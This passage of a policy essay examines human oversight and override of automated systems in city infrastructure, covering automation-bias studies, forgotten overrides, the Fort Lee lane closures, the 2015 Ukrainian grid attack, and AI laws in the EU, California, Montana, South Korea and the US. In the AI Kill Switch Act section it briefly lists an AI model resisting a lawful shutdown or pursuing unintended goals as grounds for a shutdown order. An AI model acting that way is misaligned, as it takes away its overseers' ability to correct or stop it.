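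An air traffic control simulation with 192 participants provides more direct evidence. Some participants had automation that highlighted aircraft in conflict, some had automation that resolved the conflicts, and some had both. The automation failed once. When only the conflict resolution failed, participants who also had highlighting noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than those without it, and their miss rate was 8 percentage points lower. But when the highlighting failed at the same time, their miss rate was 15 percentage points higher than that of participants who had never had it. A separate alarm is therefore a good safeguard only if somebody tests it regularly.

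Experiments on other kinds of work give very different error rates, partly because they count different things. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave AI suggestions to tutors and to paid online participants who were judging tutoring decisions. When the AI showed only a wrong label, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and online participants 75.5%. Some would have been wrong anyway, so these figures exaggerate the AI's influence. But people who saw no suggestions did significantly better on the same questions, so the suggestions misled some participants.

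*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US military academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task. Participants followed incorrect AI advice at rates of only 9.0% and 3.9% in the two samples. They made their own identification before they saw the advice, which may have made them rely on it less. The experiment didn't test whether people notice a problem when the system gives no warning, and such silent failures are the greater danger in a control room.

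People may correct more of an automated system's mistakes if corrections are easier to make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-generated annotations. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Staff at a traffic centre will therefore probably accept some bad timing plans if they can accept a plan with one click but must complete a form to reject it.

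Experts doing their own jobs seem less easily misled by automation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found people relied too heavily on automation and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks that matched their real work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. A grid dispatcher would probably do better than those workers, but four studies from other fields are weak evidence for relying on a dispatcher's judgment.

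Researchers have tested several remedies. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) compared people working alone with crews of two in a simulated flight task. Crews were just as likely to follow wrong instructions and to miss problems that the automation hadn't flagged. Training about over-reliance on automation made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss problems. In a smaller experiment, eight people answered questions about the situation while supervising automated air traffic control. The questions reduced the peaks in their workload after a failure, but didn't clearly make the traffic safer. Training therefore seems worthwhile, but adding a second person is a poor substitute for a reliable alarm.

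### Overrides that nobody cancels

An override made for a good reason can stay in place long after that reason has gone. For example, a building manager might speed up a fan to clear paint fumes, then go home and forget to release the override.

Suppose the timetable runs the fan for 12 hours a day, five days a week. If an override leaves the fan on, it runs for 168 hours a week instead of 60. At 10 kilowatts, the extra 108 hours use 1,080 kilowatt-hours a week, or about 56,000 a year, not counting the energy needed to heat or cool the additional air.

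In *How People Actually Use Thermostats*, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked people in an online survey for photographs of their programmable thermostats at home. About half of the thermostats were on "long-term hold", a manual setting that overrides the programmed timetable until somebody cancels it. People who volunteer photographs may not be typical. Some of them probably wanted a constant temperature because they were at home all day, so the photographs don't show how many overrides had been forgotten.

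There is no well-established figure for forgotten overrides in large buildings, and estimates of the energy they waste are indirect. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory estimated in 2017 that limiting heating and cooling to the hours when people are likely to be inside would save American commercial buildings about 6% of their energy. Forgotten overrides can account for only part of that waste, because many buildings have poorly set schedules.

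Forgotten overrides can also harm people directly. If a technician forces a heating valve shut during a summer repair and forgets to reopen it, the tenants will have no heating on the first cold day of autumn. Traffic signals that an engineer set to fixed timings for roadworks may keep delaying pedestrians after the road has reopened.

The obvious remedy is automatic expiry. Many offices already have a button that gives people working late two more hours of heating or cooling before the timetable resumes. Mushkani's time limits apply the same idea to whole systems. But expiry can remove protection that somebody still needs. If a caretaker raises the heating for a sick tenant, it shouldn't drop at midnight without warning. A better timer would alert the caretaker beforehand and let him renew the override with a button.

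Logs help with overrides that have no natural end date. Newer versions of BACnet can record who issued each command and when, although manufacturers may leave this feature out. A manager could then review every override more than a week old and ask the person who issued it whether to keep it. Timers are common, but their widespread use doesn't show how much energy they save or how often they leave somebody cold.

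### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having little power to prevent the failure. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, not whether it had closed, so the operators believed it was shut and cut back the emergency cooling. The official inquiry found that the operators' actions had made the accident much worse, but traced those actions partly to poor training, unclear procedures and the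 design of the control room.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. It argues that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to intervene and enough control to do it. A duty engineer who must approve 300 automatic changes to signal timing in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each, even if she does nothing else. If one of them leads to an injury, the record will show that she approved it but not how little time she had.

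But an operator can have too little control and still be at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators blamed her distraction but also criticised Uber's weak safety management and poor supervision of drivers.

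A fair review therefore needs a log of what the operator did, what she could see, what choices she had and how long she had to act. It should also examine the decisions of designers and managers. The 2003 blackout task force proposed legal protection for dispatchers, but that alone would not make anyone else answerable for a confusing display. The idea that detailed logs and wider reviews lead to fairer blame remains untested.

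### A traffic study in Fort Lee

Some overrides go wrong because the person in charge wants them to cause harm. In 2013 the mayor of Fort Lee, New Jersey, declined to endorse Governor Chris Christie for re-election. Fort Lee is at one end of the George Washington Bridge to New York, and cones normally reserved three of the 12 toll lanes on the bridge's upper level for local drivers during the morning rush. On the first day of the school year, officials cut the three lanes to one.

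The officials overrode a standing traffic arrangement much as an engineer might override a signal plan, though no software was involved. Bridget Anne Kelly, the governor's deputy chief of staff, had written to David Wildstein, an official at the Port Authority, which runs the bridge: "Time for some traffic problems in Fort Lee." Wildstein and Bill Baroni, the authority's deputy executive director, presented the change as a traffic study, and engineers recorded the length of the queues to support that story. School buses sat in traffic for hours, and an ambulance struggled to reach someone having a heart attack. After four days the authority's executive director learned what was happening and restored the lanes.

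A jury convicted Kelly and Baroni of fraud and of conspiring to violate residents' civil rights, and Wildstein pleaded guilty. An appeals court threw out the civil rights convictions because the law had not clearly established a right to travel within a state. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the fraud convictions too. Justice Elena Kagan accepted that the evidence showed deception and abuse of power, but wrote that the federal fraud laws at issue protect only money and property. She held that deciding who may use a lane is an exercise of regulatory power, and that the wages of the engineers and extra toll collectors were an incidental cost of the scheme.

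Despite the ruling, state law may still punish such behaviour as official misconduct, and the case would have been different if the officials had taken bribes or used public workers for private jobs. But these federal fraud laws may well not cover someone who retimes a town's signals out of spite, without seeking money or property. A city therefore can't rely on them to deter abuse, and needs to make abuse difficult.

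Requiring Baroni to approve Wildstein's order would have achieved nothing, because both took part in the scheme. A second approver has to be independent of the first. The authority could also have required a written plan for any traffic study, with notice to the town before workers moved the cones. An official inventing a study would then have had to explain what question it was supposed to answer. Keeping records also matters, because the email about traffic problems became public only after state legislators demanded documents. The case makes these precautions look sensible, but it doesn't show whether they would work.

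### Passing the burden to the neighbours

An override can be unfair even when it is honest and popular. In January 2018 Leonia, a small town beside Fort Lee, closed about 60 of its streets to outside drivers during rush hours. Navigation apps had been sending people through the town to avoid queues for the bridge. The residents had a real grievance, but the closures didn't reduce the number of people who wanted to cross the bridge, so at least some of the traffic had to go elsewhere. A judge struck down the restrictions that August because the town had not obtained the state's approval.

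A well-organised district could use a civic board in the same way to win an exemption from rotating power cuts. Other districts would then lose power more often and may never learn why. If the board hears only from the district seeking the exemption, it will see no reason to refuse.

To guard against this, every request for an exemption could state who would bear the burden instead, and a reviewer from outside the district could hear from those people before approving it. In an emergency, the review would have to come afterward, and the exemption would expire unless the reviewer renewed it. The state's role in the Leonia dispute shows that a higher authority can stop a town from acting alone, but the town's neighbours endured the closures for about seven months first.

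### Another way in

An attacker could also use any channel that lets an engineer override a system remotely. In December 2015, attackers used stolen credentials to enter the networks of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers through the companies' own remote controls, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored power within hours by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

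Authentication, or checking who is sending a command, is the basic protection. It should cover a fire engine's request for a green light as well as a dispatcher's order to black out a feeder. It works poorly once an attacker has stolen a valid login, as in Ukraine. Requiring approval from a second person with a separate account makes an attack harder, because the attacker then needs both logins. The flight experiment in which crews did no better than individuals doesn't count against this, because it tested only whether two people notice more mistakes than one.

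Each check takes time. A second approval is reasonable for changing a load-shedding list months in advance, but could be disastrous when a dispatcher has only minutes to prevent a blackout. For urgent actions, operators can limit what a single remote command may do and have a separate device enforce the limit, as the conflict monitor does at a traffic signal. Security teams can test these protections by staging attacks on a copy of the system. They should also rehearse shutting off all remote access, because the Ukrainian recovery depended on people who could still run the network by hand.

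## What does the law require?

Operators can choose to keep staff who can take over by hand, but several legislatures have considered requiring human control of AI in critical infrastructure. The European Union and South Korea passed such laws. California considered two bills and passed neither, and Montana enacted its bill after dropping the requirement. These measures add to older rules for each system, such as the grid reliability standards. They mostly give powers to the operator's staff or a regulator, and very few to residents.

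### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises point 2 of the Act's Annex III as covering AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

Under Article 14, a company that provides a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can ignore or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A safe state need not be a useful one. Traffic signals flashing red are safe enough, but someone with a walking frame would much rather have fixed timings with a walk phase. The act mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust but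 does not require them.

Article 26 requires the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, which here would be a utility or a city, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This gives staff the authority to use the override ability that Article 14 provides.

Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend use of a system and tell the provider and the authorities if it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed. The evidentiary threshold is low, close to that of the endangerment standard in American drinking-water law. But the article does not mention the harm that suspension could cause, so an operator whose AI helps to keep a grid stable will want a tested fallback whether or not the act requires one. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs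 for at least six months, about twice as long as the standard period for some North American control-room recordings.

### What is left for residents

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the act may complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. The authority must take the complaint into account, and it can order an operator to correct or withdraw a system. It doesn't have to pause the system while it investigates, and the act sets no deadline for an answer. The complaint must concern a breach of the act, and a system that makes a pedestrian wait two minutes at every crossing may cause real harm without breaching it.

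Two other protections would have helped her, but both expressly exclude the infrastructure systems in point 2 of Annex III. Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. Providers also register infrastructure systems nationally rather than in the EU's public database, so a resident may struggle to find out that one exists.

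There are two reasons to treat infrastructure differently, but neither justifies omitting the impact assessment. A load-shedding program selects a feeder rather than a person, and publishing how it selects could help an attacker. But a city could assess whether a signal system disadvantages slow walkers without publishing anything an attacker could use. Article 9 still requires the provider to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but the provider may never have seen the street where the city installs its product.

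European data protection law fills little of this gap. It lets people ask for human intervention in decisions that software makes about them using their personal data, if the effects are legal or similarly significant. That might cover an algorithm that disconnects one household over its payment record, but probably not one that cuts power to a whole feeder without using personal data about the people who live there.

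### Which optimisers fall outside

Much of a city's automation is outside the act because it isn't AI as the act defines it. The recitals, which explain a regulation's purpose, exclude software that only executes rules written by people. Frequency relays, boiler timers and fixed signal plans all work this way.

For the rest, the test is whether the system is a "safety component". The Commission published draft guidelines on this in May 2026. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, they allow only a narrow route into the high-risk category, and a system must meet several conditions at once. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* says a system is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce a risk to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The second criterion can cover software with no intended safety purpose.

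Applied to the systems in a city, the two tests would probably give these results:

| System | Safety component? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI that closes a gas valve when it predicts a leak | Yes | Its purpose is to prevent harm |
| AI that picks lines to cut in order to stop a grid collapse | Yes | It protects the network, and a failure could black out a region |
| AI that retimes signals to reduce queues | Doubtful | If the conflict monitor works, a failure mostly causes delay |
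| AI that trims an office's heating bill | No | Point 2 covers the supply of heating, and a failure usually causes discomfort |

The third row matters most to pedestrians, and lawyers could argue it either way. A recital describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". On that wording, an AI controller could fall outside the definition because the signals depend on it, which is an odd result. It might still qualify under the test of what happens on failure, for example if bad timings left traffic queuing on a level crossing. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) can't settle the matter, because it states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

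The duties do not apply yet, even to systems that clearly qualify under Annex III. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them. The law firm Arthur Cox gives the new date as 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. McCann FitzGerald writes that the substantive obligations have not otherwise changed.

The act exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The newsletter datalawgy gives the same date in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A city could therefore install an AI system in November 2027 and run it for more than two and a half years before Articles 14 and 26 applied. A private utility that never redesigned its system might not have to comply at all.

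### California's first attempt

State senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 833 in 2025 to put "a human in the loop" in California's critical infrastructure. The bill would have applied to state agencies that use AI or automated decision systems to operate, manage, oversee or control access to infrastructure, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025). It would have covered adaptive signals that Caltrans, the state's transport department, is piloting on some corridors, but not a city's own signals or a private utility.

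A human would have had to monitor each system in real time and approve every action before the system carried it out. That is close to impossible for traffic signals, because twenty junctions that adjust their timing every 90 seconds would require 800 approvals an hour, or one every four and a half seconds.

The bill had an exception for such cases. An early draft, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), exempted existing systems if a pause for human oversight would destabilise them. The July 2025 version was broader, letting an agency review a system's actions periodically if its own oversight staff found that prior approval was "substantially disruptive". The bill set no interval for these reviews and required no outside check on the finding. Nearly all fast controllers would have ended up under the exception, monitored by someone watching a screen, a task people do badly after half an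 hour. The bill also never required a way to stop the system. Refusing approval would have stopped it, but agencies using the exception would not have been approving actions in advance.

Each agency would have assessed its systems once a year and sent a summary to the Department of Technology. The public could not have obtained the summary under the state's records law.

The bill met little resistance at first. The Senate passed it 37–0 on 3 June 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB833*, 2025). Its supporters included the campaign group Oakland Privacy, which argued that trial and error is "not an option with critical infrastructure". The main industry opponent, TechNet, objected to an incident-reporting scheme, which McNerney agreed to remove. The Assembly's privacy committee approved the bill 15–0.

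Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025) put the bill's cost to the Department of Technology at $1.8 million in the first year and $1.5 million a year after that. The emergency services office expected to spend $4.6 million in the first year and then $2.6 million a year, mostly on six new posts and monitoring tools. The total across all agencies might have reached tens of millions of dollars a year, but nobody could give a more precise figure without knowing how many systems the bill covered. In a state survey on "high-risk" automated decision systems, all 198 agencies that replied reported none. The survey's definition covered decisions about people, on matters such as housing or credit, so an agency that ran traffic signals with AI could still report none.

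The bill stalled there in August 2025. A year later, the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) lists it as "Hold in committee" and gives no reason. Cost is the most likely explanation, but the committee held many bills that day. The California State Association of Counties' *Legislative Update* says bills held at those hearings are "effectively dead" because the session ended on 31 August. By then, the bill's starting date of 1 July 2026 had passed.

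### Spam filters and reclosers

McNerney tried again with SB 1011 after his first bill stalled (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*). It covered electricity and gas utilities, which SB 833 had left out. As introduced in February 2026, it included the override process, the human approval rule and a ban on high-risk systems that could act independently. "High-risk" included any automated system that issued or prioritised operational actions such as switching a line or isolating a fault.

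That definition caused most of the trouble. A recloser cuts the power to a faulty line and then tests, usually a few times, whether the fault has cleared. If a dispatcher took 30 seconds to approve the cut, current could flow into a fallen line during that time. Gas valves that close in an earthquake must also act quickly.

The Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications concluded that the bill would apply to both devices and to the systems that let control rooms monitor voltage and trade power in real time. It also noted that the bill did not exempt equipment already in service. Utilities might have had to put existing reclosers through 18 months of supervised trial. The California Municipal Utilities Association called the bill a "de-facto ban" on automated decision systems for public utilities and noted that it exempted spam filters and firewalls but not reclosers.

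The utilities had the stronger argument, though the bill could be read another way. It defined an automated decision system as one that assists or replaces human discretion. A recloser's first action has always been too fast for anyone to exercise discretion over it, so the definition arguably didn't cover it. A court might have accepted that reading, but a utility could hardly rely on that chance when planning its fire protection.

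People can control a recloser through its settings, as they can the grid's relays. Californian utilities already turn off automatic reclosing on some lines in fire season, because re-energising a damaged line can start a fire. A bill that required an engineer to approve such settings, but not each action the device takes, would have kept human control without the delay.

The unions that sponsored SB 1011 worried instead that utilities could extend AI to operational decisions without proper rules. In the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1011* (2026), the California Federation of Labor Unions explained that utilities now use AI mainly to search documents. Generative AI sometimes invents facts, and the federation argued that even a small error in a map or an equipment record could lead to a failure to detect a gas leak or a wildfire. It also feared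 that utilities would lay off the engineers and field staff whose experience keeps the network safe.

The unions' concern about records is a good one, although they have an interest in those jobs and their statement doesn't cite an accident of this kind. A wrong map can lead a crew to dig where a gas main runs, and a person usually has time to check a map before anyone relies on it. The original bill treated changing a map and opening a recloser alike, although human approval suits only the map change.

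### The version that might have worked

In April McNerney accepted a different bill. Under it, the state's utilities commission would adopt standards for AI models by the start of 2028, and could prohibit a model that would harm safe, affordable and reliable service. The bill used the state's existing definition of AI, which requires a system to infer its outputs from the input it receives, so it probably would not have covered a recloser with fixed settings.

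The April version also set requirements for human review. Reviewers would need expertise in the area, enough time and data to evaluate the AI's output, and "unimpeded authority to reject, modify, or defer" without being penalized for using it. The utility would have to employ enough reviewers and could not set performance targets or workflows that made rejection impractical. Green found that policies calling for "meaningful" human input had left the word undefined, and these requirements are about as good a definition as a legislature has attempted. A utility that gave an engineer 96 seconds for each decision and marked her down for delays would clearly have violated them.

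The bill still required human review of any AI whose actions could foreseeably cause an injury or an outage. If a utility had installed a protective device that used machine learning, the objection about speed would have applied again.

The next committee loosened the bill again. Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1011* (2026) records amendments of 14 May that let the commission decide how many reviewers were enough and which high-risk or safety-sensitive uses needed human approval. The amendments also removed several detailed requirements, partly to save money. Running the scheme would have cost the commission high hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which customers would have paid through their bills. This flexibility could have let the commission sensibly exempt fast devices, but it could also have let it require very little.

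This bill will not settle the question. It had passed three committees, by votes of 13–3, 7–2 and 5–2, when McNerney had it moved to the inactive file on 28 May. LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) gives no reason for the move and shows no vote of the full Senate. The session is now over, so either proposal would need a new bill.

### How Montana lost its off switch

As introduced, Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (Montana Legislature, 2025) had one of the clearest override requirements in any of these measures. The requirement applied when AI controlled critical infrastructure wholly or partly. The deployer had to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". Before a full shutdown, the deployer had to consider what it might disrupt, which allowed for cases where switching off would itself cause damage. The deployer also had to test, every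 year, a fallback that would keep the facility running without the AI, which is almost exactly a safe fallback state.

Montana's governor signed the state's law on 16 April 2025. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the deployer only has to develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised standard. The policy is required "after deploying the system", with no deadline, and a plan written for federal purposes is enough. The duty applies only if the AI makes, or substantially influences, a "consequential decision". MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) notes that the law doesn't define this phrase. The law lists exceptions, such as narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work, which closely match a list in the EU's AI Act.

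The rest of the act could make it harder for a city to restore the off-switch requirement. It requires any government restriction on private use of computing, including a city's or town's, to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts rarely uphold restrictions under a test that strict. The introduced text named the ability to return infrastructure to human control as a compelling interest, but the Montana Legislature replaced it in the final text with ensuring that a facility develops a risk management policy. The act's list of compelling interests isn't exhaustive, so a city that required a private utility to keep an off switch could still argue that safety justified it. But the city could no longer make its best argument, that the act itself names human control as a compelling interest.

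### Rules for American federal agencies

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, governs how federal agencies use AI. It replaced M-24-10, issued in 2024. The memorandum doesn't bind cities, states or private utilities, but it can apply to federal bodies that run infrastructure, such as the Bonneville Power Administration, which operates much of the high-voltage grid in the Pacific Northwest.

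The memorandum presumes that AI is "high-impact" when it performs safety-critical functions in critical infrastructure. The agency must test the system, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide for human oversight and intervention. Where practicable, the system needs a fail-safe that limits serious harm. Agencies had a year to comply, and must stop using high-impact AI that does not meet these requirements unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

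Under M-25-21, people affected by a decision made with AI should have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". M-24-10 also told agencies to let people opt out of AI that affected their rights and deal with a human instead, where practicable, but M-25-21 dropped the opt-out. Losing it matters less for a power grid than for a benefits office, because nobody can opt out of a grid's frequency control. An appeal after an outage is also of limited use to someone who needed the electricity at the time.

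### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's act took effect on 22 January 2026, so its duties already apply while the EU's are on hold. It classes AI as "high-impact" if it could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields, which include energy supply, drinking water and transport. Companies that develop such AI, or offer products and services that use it, must have plans for managing risk and for protecting users. People must manage and supervise the system, and the company must keep documents showing how it meets these duties.

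Unlike Article 14, the Korean act doesn't explicitly require a stop button. Supervision might include the power to halt a system, but a company could also read it as a duty to watch. The act is more generous on explanations. It states as a principle that people significantly affected by AI should be able to get a clear account of the main criteria behind its results, as far as is technically and reasonably possible, and it makes no exception for infrastructure.

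The science ministry can investigate a suspected breach, including after a complaint, and order the company to stop or correct it. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large utility is therefore likely to worry more about an order to correct its system than about the fine.

### A kill switch for somebody else

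Two members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It is aimed at developers of the most powerful models, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The bill does not seem to be aimed at city systems, although its sponsors mention AI that controls transport.

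The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill that applies to a company only if it runs AI that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, offers that AI to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A traffic department that bought such a model to time its signals would meet the first condition but not the other two. Most controllers in a city don't use such a model.

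Covered companies would have to be able to cut off users or shut a model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a model resisting a lawful shutdown, pursuing a goal nobody intended, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended behaviour. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail.

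The bill lets the secretary give orders only after an incident "has occurred", a much higher bar than the drinking-water law's "may present". It also directs the secretary to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down, when there is credible evidence of a risk, but only as part of what companies must be technically able to do.

The bill could still affect a city that depends on one of these models. A federal shutdown order would cut off every customer at once, and the company would only have to notify them "to the extent practicable". The secretary must consider the danger to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and one of the measures listed is moving dependent operations to a backup system, which the city would need to have ready.

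### Who may override, and who may ask

| Measure | Status | Who could act | Grounds | What a resident can start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with these duties from December 2027 | Operator's staff, or a national authority | Staff judgement, or a reason to suspect risk | A complaint about a breach |
| SB 833 | Held in committee | State agency staff | None specified | Nothing |
| SB 1011, final version | Inactive | Utility staff, or the commission | Harm to safe, affordable or reliable service, for the commission's ban | Nothing new |
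| Montana's act | In force | No new power | None | Nothing |
| M-25-21 | Issued April 2025 | Federal agency staff | Risk of significant harm | An appeal, "when appropriate" |
| South Korea's act | In force | Company staff, or the ministry | A breach of the act, for the ministry's orders | A complaint about a breach |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced | Homeland Security | An incident that has occurred | Nothing |

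None of these measures lets a resident override a system or requires anyone to decide on her override request by a deadline. The European and Korean complaint procedures come closest, but both depend on a breach of the law, while Mushkani's proposal would let her act on the basis of a measured harm. If a controller lawfully makes her wait too long at a signal, or cuts power to her district more often than to others, she can only ask the engineer or the utility to change it.

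A city could offer residents more than the law requires without waiting for new legislation. The AI Act doesn't prevent a city from considering residents' requests about signals it runs itself. Montana's Right to Compute Act probably doesn't either, because it protects private use of computing and a city's signal controllers belong to the city.

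## How should authority be divided among operators, residents and regulators?

A resident who can only ask for a change depends on someone else being willing and quick enough to act. If she can make the change herself, she and the operator may give opposite commands. People defend four main positions on how to divide authority, partly because they have different timescales in mind.

### Operators alone should act in real time

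On 1 July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend, while their collision-avoidance device instructed them to climb. The crew followed the controller. The other aircraft was also descending, as its own device had instructed, and the two collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The crews would probably have missed each other if both had followed their devices. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose work Mushkani cites, argues that accidents are especially likely where two controllers share responsibility for one process. A similar conflict could arise on a power grid if a dispatcher disconnected a feeder to save the network and a city official ordered the utility to reconnect it.

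An operator with sole authority can harm people. A dispatcher sees megawatts on her screen, not conditions in the homes that lose power, and she doesn't sit through the outage herself. When Xcel locked its customers' thermostats, people in very hot houses had no one but Xcel to appeal to.

Defenders of single command can answer that the person in command doesn't have to write her own rules. After Überlingen, aviation authorities kept both the controllers and the collision-avoidance devices, and explicitly required pilots to follow the device if the two conflict. The accident is therefore a good argument for deciding in advance which commands take priority, but a weaker one for not letting residents give commands at all.

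### Each household should control its own devices

TURN, the Californian consumer group, took roughly this position when it opposed the state's locked thermostat. Southern California Edison later argued for an override switch for commercial reasons. Among legal scholars, Kaminski and Urban come closest with their individual right to contest AI decisions, although they weren't writing about thermostats.

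The case for letting residents override automated systems is strongest inside the home, where the occupant is best placed to notice danger. If she cools the room unnecessarily on an ordinary day, she pays for the extra electricity.

If a resident opts out of automated control during a shortage, her neighbours may also bear the consequences, unless the utility has planned for people opting out. A right to opt out also doesn't help someone who can't work the thermostat, so they need a guaranteed minimum like Germany's, which applies automatically.

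Nor can household control settle disputes over shared equipment such as traffic signals.

### A civic board should be able to hold a policy

Mushkani defends a board's power over shared systems on the grounds that audits and incident databases help people discover harm but usually give nobody outside the operating organisation an enforceable power to stop it. He wants to add "civic oversight" to the operator's own oversight. The idea has a long history in participation research. Sherry Arnstein, whose 1969 "ladder of citizen participation" he cites, argued that when officials consult people without giving them power, they can claim to have listened while changing nothing.

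The main objection is that if someone is hurt during a hold, the engineers have to explain what happened, while the board members who ordered it may go back to their ordinary jobs. Mushkani would presumably reply that the board can only choose a fallback that engineers have already tested, and that it has weeks to hear their warnings. These safeguards make a dangerous hold less likely, but they don't make anyone answerable for a bad one, so a board should have to publish its reasons and record how its members voted.

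### Regulators should set limits beforehand and review afterwards

*Ethical urban AI in practice* (Galceran-Vercher and Vidal D'oleo, 2024) describes city governments that keep public registers of algorithms, commission audits, put conditions in purchasing contracts, and ban or suspend some high-risk systems. Some also set up independent oversight bodies. Most of the examples concern uses such as hiring and policing, but a regulator could apply similar measures to a load-shedding program. Another such measure is Green's proposal that agencies justify an algorithm and test its human oversight before using it.

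A regulator can compare outages across every district, spend months examining the evidence, and issue orders that a private utility must follow. But a review that takes months can't help someone whose room is dangerously hot tonight. Regulators may also fail to act even when they have the evidence, as the EPA did in Flint.

Regulators can avoid part of the delay by having operators build the limits into the equipment, such as a thermostat that unlocks at 82°F. But someone has to write the limits first, and Galceran-Vercher and Vidal D’oleo report a mismatch between the cities that have adopted AI tools and those with policies to govern them.

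### Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight

The framework by Gaube and colleagues offers a way to combine these positions because it divides oversight into three layers that work at different speeds. In the real-time layer, people watch a system as it runs and can stop or change a single output before it does harm. In the systemic layer, they look for patterns over days or weeks, then retrain the system, redesign it, or change how people use it. In the compliance layer, they enforce laws and contracts.

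A traffic engineer who holds a green light for a crowd is doing real-time oversight. Her colleagues are doing systemic oversight when they review six months of logs, find that pedestrians outside a clinic wait too long, and change the controller's priorities. An auditor who checks the crossing against accessibility rules and orders a correction works in the compliance layer. People in one layer can also pass problems to another. For example, an engineer who keeps correcting the same fault by hand can ask the designers to fix it.

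In every layer, an overseer needs both understanding and causal influence, a requirement that Gaube and colleagues take from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. Understanding depends on whether the right information reaches her, whether she notices it and whether she reads it correctly. Influence depends on her authority, skill and willingness, and on whether a workable intervention exists at that moment. People affected by city systems often have one without the other:

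| Person | What she understands | What she can change |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant with an unlocked thermostat | The temperature and her own health | The temperature |
| Tenant with a locked thermostat | The temperature and her own health | Nothing |
| Pedestrian at a slow crossing | Her own wait, but not the traffic elsewhere | Nothing beyond requesting a walk signal |
| Dispatcher choosing a feeder | The network, but not the homes on it | Who loses power |
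| Board member without access to logs | Residents' complaints | Whether a policy continues |

By this test, the tenant with the unlocked thermostat is a real-time overseer of her own home. She doesn't easily fit that role under the framework, because organisations are meant to assign oversight deliberately and train the overseers. The framework's template groups people affected by a system with its users, as part of the activity that overseers watch. Affected people can still supply information. In one example, a hospital's compliance officer orders a model to be retrained in response to patients' reports.

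A completed template can also leave out affected people entirely. In the worked example on hiring, the entry for people who use the system or are affected by it describes the hiring manager but not the applicants. A utility could just as easily list its dispatchers and leave out its customers.

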